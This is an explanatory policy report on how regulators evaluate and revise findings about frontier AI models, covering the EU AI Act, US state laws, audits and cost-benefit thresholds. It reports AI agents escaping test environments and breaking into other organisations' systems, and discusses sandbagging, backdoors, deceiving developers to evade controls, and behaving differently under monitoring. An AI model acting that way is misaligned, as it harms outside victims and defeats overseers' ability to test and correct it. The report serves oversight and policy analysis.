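The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Companies that do not sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

Signatories agree to use the best available methods and to try as hard as a capable attacker would to draw out what the model can do. They must also guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Evaluation teams should get enough time and, where appropriate, access to the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

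A signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, it should give some outside researchers free access to the model so they can keep looking for problems.

In effect, the code asks developers to arrange the kind of testing that the AI Office could carry out under Article 92. But the developer picks the evaluator and is the first to judge what access is "adequate" or "appropriate". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises the concern that this much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. The AI Office can correct for this by asking to see the evaluators' contracts and any access requests the developer refused.

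### The agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. By then it had disclosed a fourth incident.

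The Commission reacted quickly. On 31 July its officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By the next day it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports.

The AI Office seems to have sent two rounds of formal questions, which press reports often treat as one. Mätzler dates the first round to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the scientific panel that the first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

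The second round, in October, went to OpenAI and Anthropic and dealt with the escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

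Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape at that stage.

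People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from development as well as use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies can reply that they never meant to do such testing.

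Whether the exemption applies probably depends on which model escaped. If the model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption fits poorly, because the testing did not come before the model's release. If the company had not released it, the company has a stronger case under the exemption's wording. That would leave a serious gap, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and a model that can break into Hugging Face is dangerous even if it is not on sale.

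### What the Commission would have to prove

Whether a model has been released is partly a technical question. Developers train many versions of a model, and the one that escaped may differ slightly from the one on sale. The Commission would need training records to establish how closely the two are related, and would then have to make a judgement, rather than a factual finding, about how much difference makes a new model.

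The AI Office would also have to find out how each agent escaped its environment. A model that escapes a sealed environment through an unknown flaw has shown a dangerous capability, while one that uses a connection somebody left open has mainly exposed the company's poor security. Network logs, configuration files and the agent's full transcript should be enough to tell which happened. Examining the weights would add little, so in these cases the power to demand documents matters more than the power to examine internals.

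A fine requires intention or negligence on the company's part, not the model's. The Commission would therefore need to establish what staff knew before the test, whether they had considered that the agent might escape, and how long they took to notice an escape. It would not have to prove that the agent wanted to escape or knew its targets were real. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An investigator might want to check this conclusion against the models' activations, but the Commission would be wise not to base a fine on the result.

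If the Commission wants to order changes, it will need to know whether the companies' fixes work. It could run the same models in a copy of the repaired environment. If none escaped in 1,000 runs, the Commission could rule out only escape rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A large developer may run far more than 1,000 agent tests, so even a lower rate could lead to another incident. The models might also behave better if they recognised that someone was testing them.

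Finally, the Commission would have to show some connection with the EU. A systemic risk must affect the EU as a whole or a large part of it, and the public accounts do not establish that any victim was European. The Commission could argue that an agent able to break into one company could have broken into many, but what might have happened is harder to prove than the break-ins themselves.

### A unit of 36 people

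The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff a year earlier. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight of AI agents needs deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide.

Thirty-six people could manage a few serious investigations, since METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of fewer than three people. The unit is much too small to test every important release from every large developer, so it will have to choose its cases. Companies can assign as many engineers as they like to a reply, and the unit may accept a developer's explanation because it has no time to check it.

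The Commission can use outside experts to help evaluate models. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, covering risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model without a separate selection process. But the field is small, and many of the best evaluators already work with the developers, so a strict reading of the independence rules could leave the Commission with few qualified people.

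### Review by the EU courts

Recital 169 of the Act confirms that the EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. They have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, such as a recall, they review whether the Commission acted lawfully.

When a decision depends on complex science, EU judges check it for a "manifest error of assessment" rather than substitute their own view. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice explained that judges must still examine whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion.

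A case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment, shows how closely EU courts may examine technical findings. The EU had classified some powdered forms as a suspected cause of cancer, relying on a study in which rats inhaled the dust. In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification because the EU's expert committee had used the wrong particle density when it judged whether the rats' lungs had been overloaded. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. The courts could annul a finding about an AI model over a similar error, such as the choice of settings that made GLM-5.3 look nearly harmless in Japan's first test.

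The courts also consider who gave the advice. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Munich university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had refused the exemption because its expert group thought a European microscope would do. The Court struck down the refusal, partly because the experts lacked the knowledge the question required and the university had had no chance to put its case to them. If the AI Office relied on panel members who knew little about the method in dispute, it could lose in court for the same reason.

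An authority may depart from its advisers' opinion if it explains why. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU had imposed the ban against its scientific committee's advice because it feared the antibiotic would breed resistant bacteria. The court accepted that the EU could act before the danger was certain, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also required the EU's reasons for departing from the advice to meet a scientific standard comparable to the committee's own. The FDA faced no such rule when it approved aducanumab. If judges apply the same rule to the AI panel, a published opinion could constrain the Commission even though it is not binding.

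### Challenging a risk classification

A model above the Act's compute threshold falls into the systemic-risk category automatically. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no such risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel.

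A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

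Requiring new reasons stops companies from repeating the same argument, but it also means the procedure is not meant for challenging a designation that was wrong from the start. The developer would have to do that in court, normally within two months. Six months is also a long time for a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so a developer might win its reassessment only after it had replaced the model.

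## Laws and proposals for making and revising findings about AI models

Several proposals for AI would copy drug approval, although it is even slower than the EU's procedure for reassessing a model's risk classification. Other proposals borrow from financial auditing, professional licensing and bank supervision. Three American states have passed laws, and one will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028.

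### What makes drug approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before releasing it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. The ability to refuse approval also gives the regulator power over the tests, because a company that needs approval will run the experiments the regulator asks for. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. The same would be true of AI developers, which replace their models every few months.

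But approval works for drugs partly because of conditions that frontier AI did not meet when Carpenter and Ezell were writing in 2024.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A registered molecule | A model whose risks can change when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects, such as liver damage, that occur often enough to count | Many possible harms that nobody had seen, or perhaps imagined |
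| Observable testing | The regulator knows about each trial and sees the results | Developers mostly chose what to disclose |
| Observable development | Selling a new drug secretly is hard | Large training runs are visible to data centre operators, but small or foreign developers might escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell consider the second condition perhaps the most important. Testers tend to look for the failures they can already imagine. Drug regulators usually know where to look for failures, but financial regulators who ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not test a severe enough fall in house prices.

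The FDA does not fully meet the conditions either. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for some AI risks, because thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can be stored harmlessly.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. They point out that when American drug law began in 1906, the government could only inspect products and remove them from sale. It began to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that they worked. At each stage, regulators used what pharmacologists and statisticians had learned in the meantime.

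### What has changed since 2024

New York and Illinois will make frontier developers easier to identify. From January 2027, both states will require every large frontier developer operating there to file a disclosure statement, and will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can also see more of the developers' testing. The European Commission can demand a company's test records, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, though only with Anthropic's consent.

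Some of the harms have already occurred. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and investigators can study how those escapes happened. But a handful of cases are too few for the kind of statistics that the FDA uses for liver damage, and nobody has frequency data for a catastrophe that has not occurred.

The product that an authority would approve has become harder to define. When Japan's testers changed three settings, GLM-5.3's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 3.8 to 52.1 per cent. An authority that approved "GLM-5.3" without specifying the settings would have had little idea what the approved product could do.

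Open-weight models also limit how long a review can usefully take. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If approving a closed model took longer than that, people might be able to download an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities before officials had decided.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that a US approval system could survive a court challenge, but that Congress would have to create it by statute, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A statute could set short deadlines, but it would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses one. Automatic approval would reward a company for overwhelming the agency with documents, and automatic refusal would let the agency ban a model by doing nothing.

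### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Such audits can begin without a new licensing agency. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, protects its weights and makes decisions about safety. They would also choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's.

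The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader must take on trust. At the first, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that anyone was doing at the time, and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out any significant deception by it.

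METR's study of Anthropic had some features of the second level, because it covered the company's research as a whole and used extensive internal data. But METR still relied on Anthropic's own test scores and could not have ruled out deliberate deception. Until the fourth level is possible, honest auditors have to state in their reports that they assume the company did not deceive them.

Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test or assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would gain from a larger market for audits. The levels are still useful because they would stop a company from presenting a week of black-box testing as a thorough investigation.

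Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for their fees. To limit this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on certain jobs. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, because none of these safeguards stops an auditor from worrying about losing next year's contract.

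### The audits Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor of its choice every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not stop a company from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

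Illinois could have chosen the auditors itself. The Act already makes developers share the cost of running the scheme, so the state could have added the cost of the audits and assigned a firm to each company. Officials would have needed enough expertise to pick well, but the auditors would have had less reason to please the developers.

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The company sets its own thresholds for danger, so it could get a good report by faithfully following a weak framework. A good report would therefore not be a finding that the company's models are safe. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and that assessment may be more informative.

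An audit of compliance is at least feasible, because Illinois uses the company's own document as the standard. This avoids Cotra's objection that auditors have no agreed standard for the risk of losing control of AI. As better standards appear, developers will have to explain how they incorporate them.

The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to check a complicated calculation or defend a criticism months later.

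The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and explain any redactions. Officials also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no routine right to the full report, so a state agency may know little more than the public about the evidence behind the audit. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because the Act exempts any they hold from public records requests.

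A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies the audit rule covers have $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 per cent of their revenue. The embarrassment of having no audit would probably matter more to them than the penalty.

Legislators in other states considered audits and dropped them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that bills in Illinois and New York would have required them. In California, a State Assembly committee added yearly audits to the state's bill but delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York ended up with an audit requirement. Illinois's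 requirement starts two years earlier than the California committee's would have, which leaves less time for enough competent auditors to enter the business.

### What developers must report to the states

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes how New York then replaced much of its bill with similar text, and Illinois followed. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose most of their duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. By the time they release a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

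| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
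| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |

The summaries of internal use are valuable because many serious risks may arise before a model goes on sale. However, they summarise the company's own assessments, and the states keep them confidential.

The incident reports will probably be rare. The laws count a theft of weights or a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

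The break-ins of July 2026 would probably not have qualified unless investigators found deception of that kind, so the states might have heard nothing about the most instructive accidents of the year. California's bill was once broader, but according to a later summary by the California State Assembly, it was changed so that some categories cover only incidents that actually cause harm. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators will need to do the same because they can't wait until there are enough catastrophes to study.

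The baseline in the companies' draft scale for jailbreaks rises with every new release. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk avoids this weakness because it disregards information that anyone could find elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model, the broad class that includes chatbots. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given it too.

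### Authorising a use instead of a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an authority should authorise each use of a model separately, such as reading a certain kind of scan in a hospital, based on how well the model performs there. They reject the idea that the authority should understand the model's internals before letting people rely on it.

Their first reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, management consultants using AI worked better and faster on many tasks, but on one complex problem they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to reach the right answer. Approval for "consulting" in general would have covered both the tasks where AI helped and the problem where consultants using it did worse.

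Their second reason is that societies already trust experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon gets permission to operate by passing examinations and working under supervision. Afterwards, hospitals monitor the surgeon's results, patients can sue, and a professional body can withdraw the surgeon's licence.

They add that understanding a model may not help anyone control it. One clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internals and how well its answers dealt with them.

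Under this scheme, a use must meet six conditions. It must have a defined scope, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition scores 1 if the evidence shows that the use meets it, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a use with no way to appeal scores 0 even if its test results are excellent.

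That rule would block many products now in use. A review they cite examined 692 FDA-authorised AI medical devices and found that the documents for only 62 included plans for a prospective study of performance after release. Most of the others would presumably fail the monitoring requirement.

### Dangers that ordinary use would not reveal

The proposal suits hospitals and banks, where mistakes appear in the records and affect people who can complain. It works much less well for the dangers that led governments to test frontier models.

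If a hospital used a model 10,000 times without a serious failure, it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in similar uses was below about 3 in 10,000. But those successes would be no evidence against a backdoor triggered by a phrase that no doctor had typed. The same problem would arise if the model behaved well because it recognised that somebody was monitoring it.

Misuse is also hard to fit into the scheme. A criminal who asks a model for help with a pathogen will not apply for authorisation or name a responsible party. The developer could treat public access as a use, but that use would include almost everything, and an evaluator would again have to judge the model in general. The agents that escaped in 2026 had not been deployed for any use that the scheme would authorise.

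The comparison with surgeons also has limits. Surgeons make mostly different mistakes, one patient at a time. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a single flaw can cause failures in thousands of places on the same day, before anyone can withdraw permission.

Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and say it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But inspection isn't currently reliable either, because no published method has known error rates on enough models. For these dangers, an authority cannot honestly clear a model on its record or its internals, and should base its decision more on what the model could reach if it misbehaved, such as the internet, a laboratory or the company's model weights.

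### Supervising developers continuously

Supervisors of the largest American banks monitor them throughout the year instead of waiting for a yearly audit. They can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff, and they receive some figures every day. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Nuclear regulators go further and keep inspectors permanently at power plants.

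The case for continuous supervision of AI developers is strongest for models that are not publicly available. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, and an audit in January may miss a model that staff start using in February. Supervisors with continuous access could ask about the model in its first week. They would normally start by checking how the company manages its risks, then investigate further if something looked odd, perhaps by repeating a surprising test themselves.

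The method is expensive, but few companies develop frontier AI. Assigning a team of 15 to 20 to each of five companies would take 75 to 100 people, fewer than the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff in 2025. Such a system can also grow much larger, as in banking, where Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Banks and their regulators largely agree on how to measure a bank's capital and losses. AI supervisors would lack such agreement and would have to rely more on judgement, which is where expertise capture does most harm. People who spend years inside one company come to know its staff, understand its problems and accept its explanations. At the FDA, the officials who worked most closely with Biogen on aducanumab excluded their own sceptical statisticians.

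An authority could reduce this danger by moving supervisors between companies every few years and by having a second team, which has not worked with the company, review important conclusions. Each new team of supervisors would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Continuous supervision would still be better than relying on invitations like those given to METR, because the company could not end it.

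### Expiry dates and triggers for review

Under all of these arrangements, findings will soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

A finding about a safeguard might specify the version of the model, the filters in use and the tools the model could use. The finding would lapse if the company removed a filter or gave the model access to the internet. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated tests could check for smaller changes between reviews. Konrad and colleagues also propose that the authority name the person who decides whether to withdraw permission, and record how long it takes to act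 once a trigger is met.

Expiry dates prompt a review even when the relevant change is one that nobody thought to list. Whoever wants to renew an expiring decision has to keep producing evidence for it, so the burden falls on officials for a restriction and on the company for a clearance. An authority could avoid a withdrawal as slow as Makena's by giving clearances an expiry date and making the company show that they are still justified.

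A yearly review would often come too late for models that developers soon replace, but very short review periods would leave the authority repeating old tests when it should be examining new models. The authority could set a review date of about a year for findings on slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and rely on triggers for findings about the models themselves.

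Scholars call this approach planned adaptive regulation. An authority decides in advance when it will revisit a rule and arranges to collect the evidence it will need. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. EPA has often been late, and the FDA's unfinished follow-up studies show the same weakness. Such plans need funding, a deadline and some consequence for missing it.

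The state laws include modest plans of this kind. In New York, an office within the state's financial regulator will administer the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the office to publish a report every year from 2028, with any changes it recommends to the law. The office can also add reporting requirements itself. Illinois's emergency management agency must produce a similar report every year from 2029. California's technology department will advise on which developers and models the law there should cover as the technology changes, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

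Bommasani and colleagues add that a government may need to replace a measure, not just adjust its value. The compute threshold is an obvious candidate for replacement. Lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations as training becomes more efficient would also cover many harmless models, so a direct test of capability might work better.

Carpenter and Ezell see differences between jurisdictions as another way to learn, and worry that making every law identical would remove it. The differences between the three American state laws will be hard to learn from, however, because the same few companies will be subject to all three. Nobody will be able to compare audited developers with similar ones that have no audits.

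### Confidence levels, dissents and appeals

An authority can make its findings easier to revise by stating as a percentage how sure it is of each one. "The model can probably help a novice make a pathogen" might mean a 55 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance. With a number, later reviewers can better judge how much new evidence it should take to change the conclusion. Outsiders can also check the authority's judgement over time. If its judgement is sound, about seven in ten of the findings it gave a 70 per cent chance should turn out to be right. This check will be rough, because there will be few findings and many of them can never be settled.

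When experts cannot agree on one number, Konrad and colleagues want the authority to publish named minority reports instead of averaging the estimates. If four testers put the chance of danger at 5 per cent and a fifth puts it at 80, the average is 20 per cent, which none of them believes. The fifth may have noticed something the others missed. Later reviewers can use a published dissent to see where to look, as insurers and hospitals did with the FDA statistician's objections to aducanumab.

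The company also needs a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors before an audit report is published, but not influence the conclusions. For government decisions, Mark and Scher advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because American constitutional law requires a fair procedure only when the government takes away something a person has a right to. They consider the risk of losing a case on this point small.

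A useful appeal would be heard by people who had not made the original finding and who could see the secret evidence. Anthropic had no such appeal when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5. The restriction could stay in force during the appeal, to prevent a repeat of the Makena case, provided the appeal had a short deadline.

Someone harmed by a model that an authority wrongly cleared, or an outside researcher who finds a fault the testers missed, has as much reason to appeal as a developer hurt by a mistaken finding. The state laws do little to provide for this. They let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but officials must review only the reports that developers send and may choose whether to review the public's.

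### How likely must danger be?

An authority will usually have to act before it is certain, and a simple calculation shows how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C*₁ the cost of restricting a harmless model, and *C*₂ the cost of clearing a dangerous one. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*₁, and clearing it has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Restriction is cheaper when *pC*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*₁, which is the same as

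*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

Suppose clearing a dangerous model would do 9 units of harm, briefly suspending a harmless one would do 1, and imposing a lasting ban on a harmless one would do 6. A suspension is then justified when *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/10, or 10 per cent. A ban is justified when *p* is above 6/15, or 40 per cent. The authority can therefore suspend a model on evidence that would be too weak to justify a ban.

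In the earlier example of a hypothetical deception probe, a flagged model had a 28 per cent chance of being deceptive when 2 per cent of all models were. Assume for simplicity that every deceptive model is dangerous and every other model harmless.

| Decision | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it | 0 | 9 | 2.52 |
| Suspend it briefly | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
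| Ban it | 6 | 0 | 4.32 |

The authority should suspend the model and test it again. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flagged it, the probability would rise to 88 per cent, which is more than enough for a ban.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table's figures rest on the assumption that a suspension prevents the harm, but it may only postpone it. If the authority learned nothing during the suspension and then cleared the model anyway, the expected cost would be 0.72 + 2.52 = 3.24, compared with 2.52 for clearing it at once. If testing during the suspension instead identifies a fraction *s* of dangerous models and never finds a harmless one dangerous, the suspension is worthwhile when *s* is above 0.72/2.52, or about 29 per cent. Officials who suspend a model should therefore have a test in mind that could change their decision.

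*C*₂ should also include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If other models could already do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, as Anthropic found, restricting Fable 5 prevented little of that harm, however serious it might have been. By the same argument, an authority could leave each of ten similar models unrestricted, so it might have to consider them together.

If an authority wrongly clears a model that runs on the developer's computers, it can later order the company to switch the model off, so *C*₂ covers only the damage done before then. Once a developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them, and *C*₂ includes all the harm that people may ever do with the copies. If release raised *C*₂ from 9 to 54, even a lasting ban on it would be justified above 10 per cent. The authority would have to decide before the release, because a later ban would mostly affect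 people who obey the law.

If *C*₂ is large enough, the formula can justify almost any restriction. If it were a million, a danger with a probability of about six in a million would justify a ban costing 6, and no tester could honestly rule out a probability that small. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the harshest response just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome, and say that the analysis should include how people would probably respond to that outcome. It should also include the dangers that a restriction creates. A ban on Mythos 5, for example, could have left open the software flaws that companies in Project Glasswing were using it to find.

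The probability may be little better than a guess. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 30 per cent, the authority can work out which disagreement to settle first by checking whether its decision would change within that range. With the costs above, a ban would be unjustified anywhere in the range, but whether a suspension was justified would depend on which experts the authority believed.

Finally, a wrongful restriction usually harms a company and its customers, while a wrongful clearance may harm strangers. The company has reason to exaggerate *C*₁, and officials who expect blame for a disaster have reason to exaggerate *C*₂. Testers can help to estimate *p*, but elected politicians or officials who answer to them should set *C*₁ and *C*₂ and publish the values before they know which model the rule will affect.
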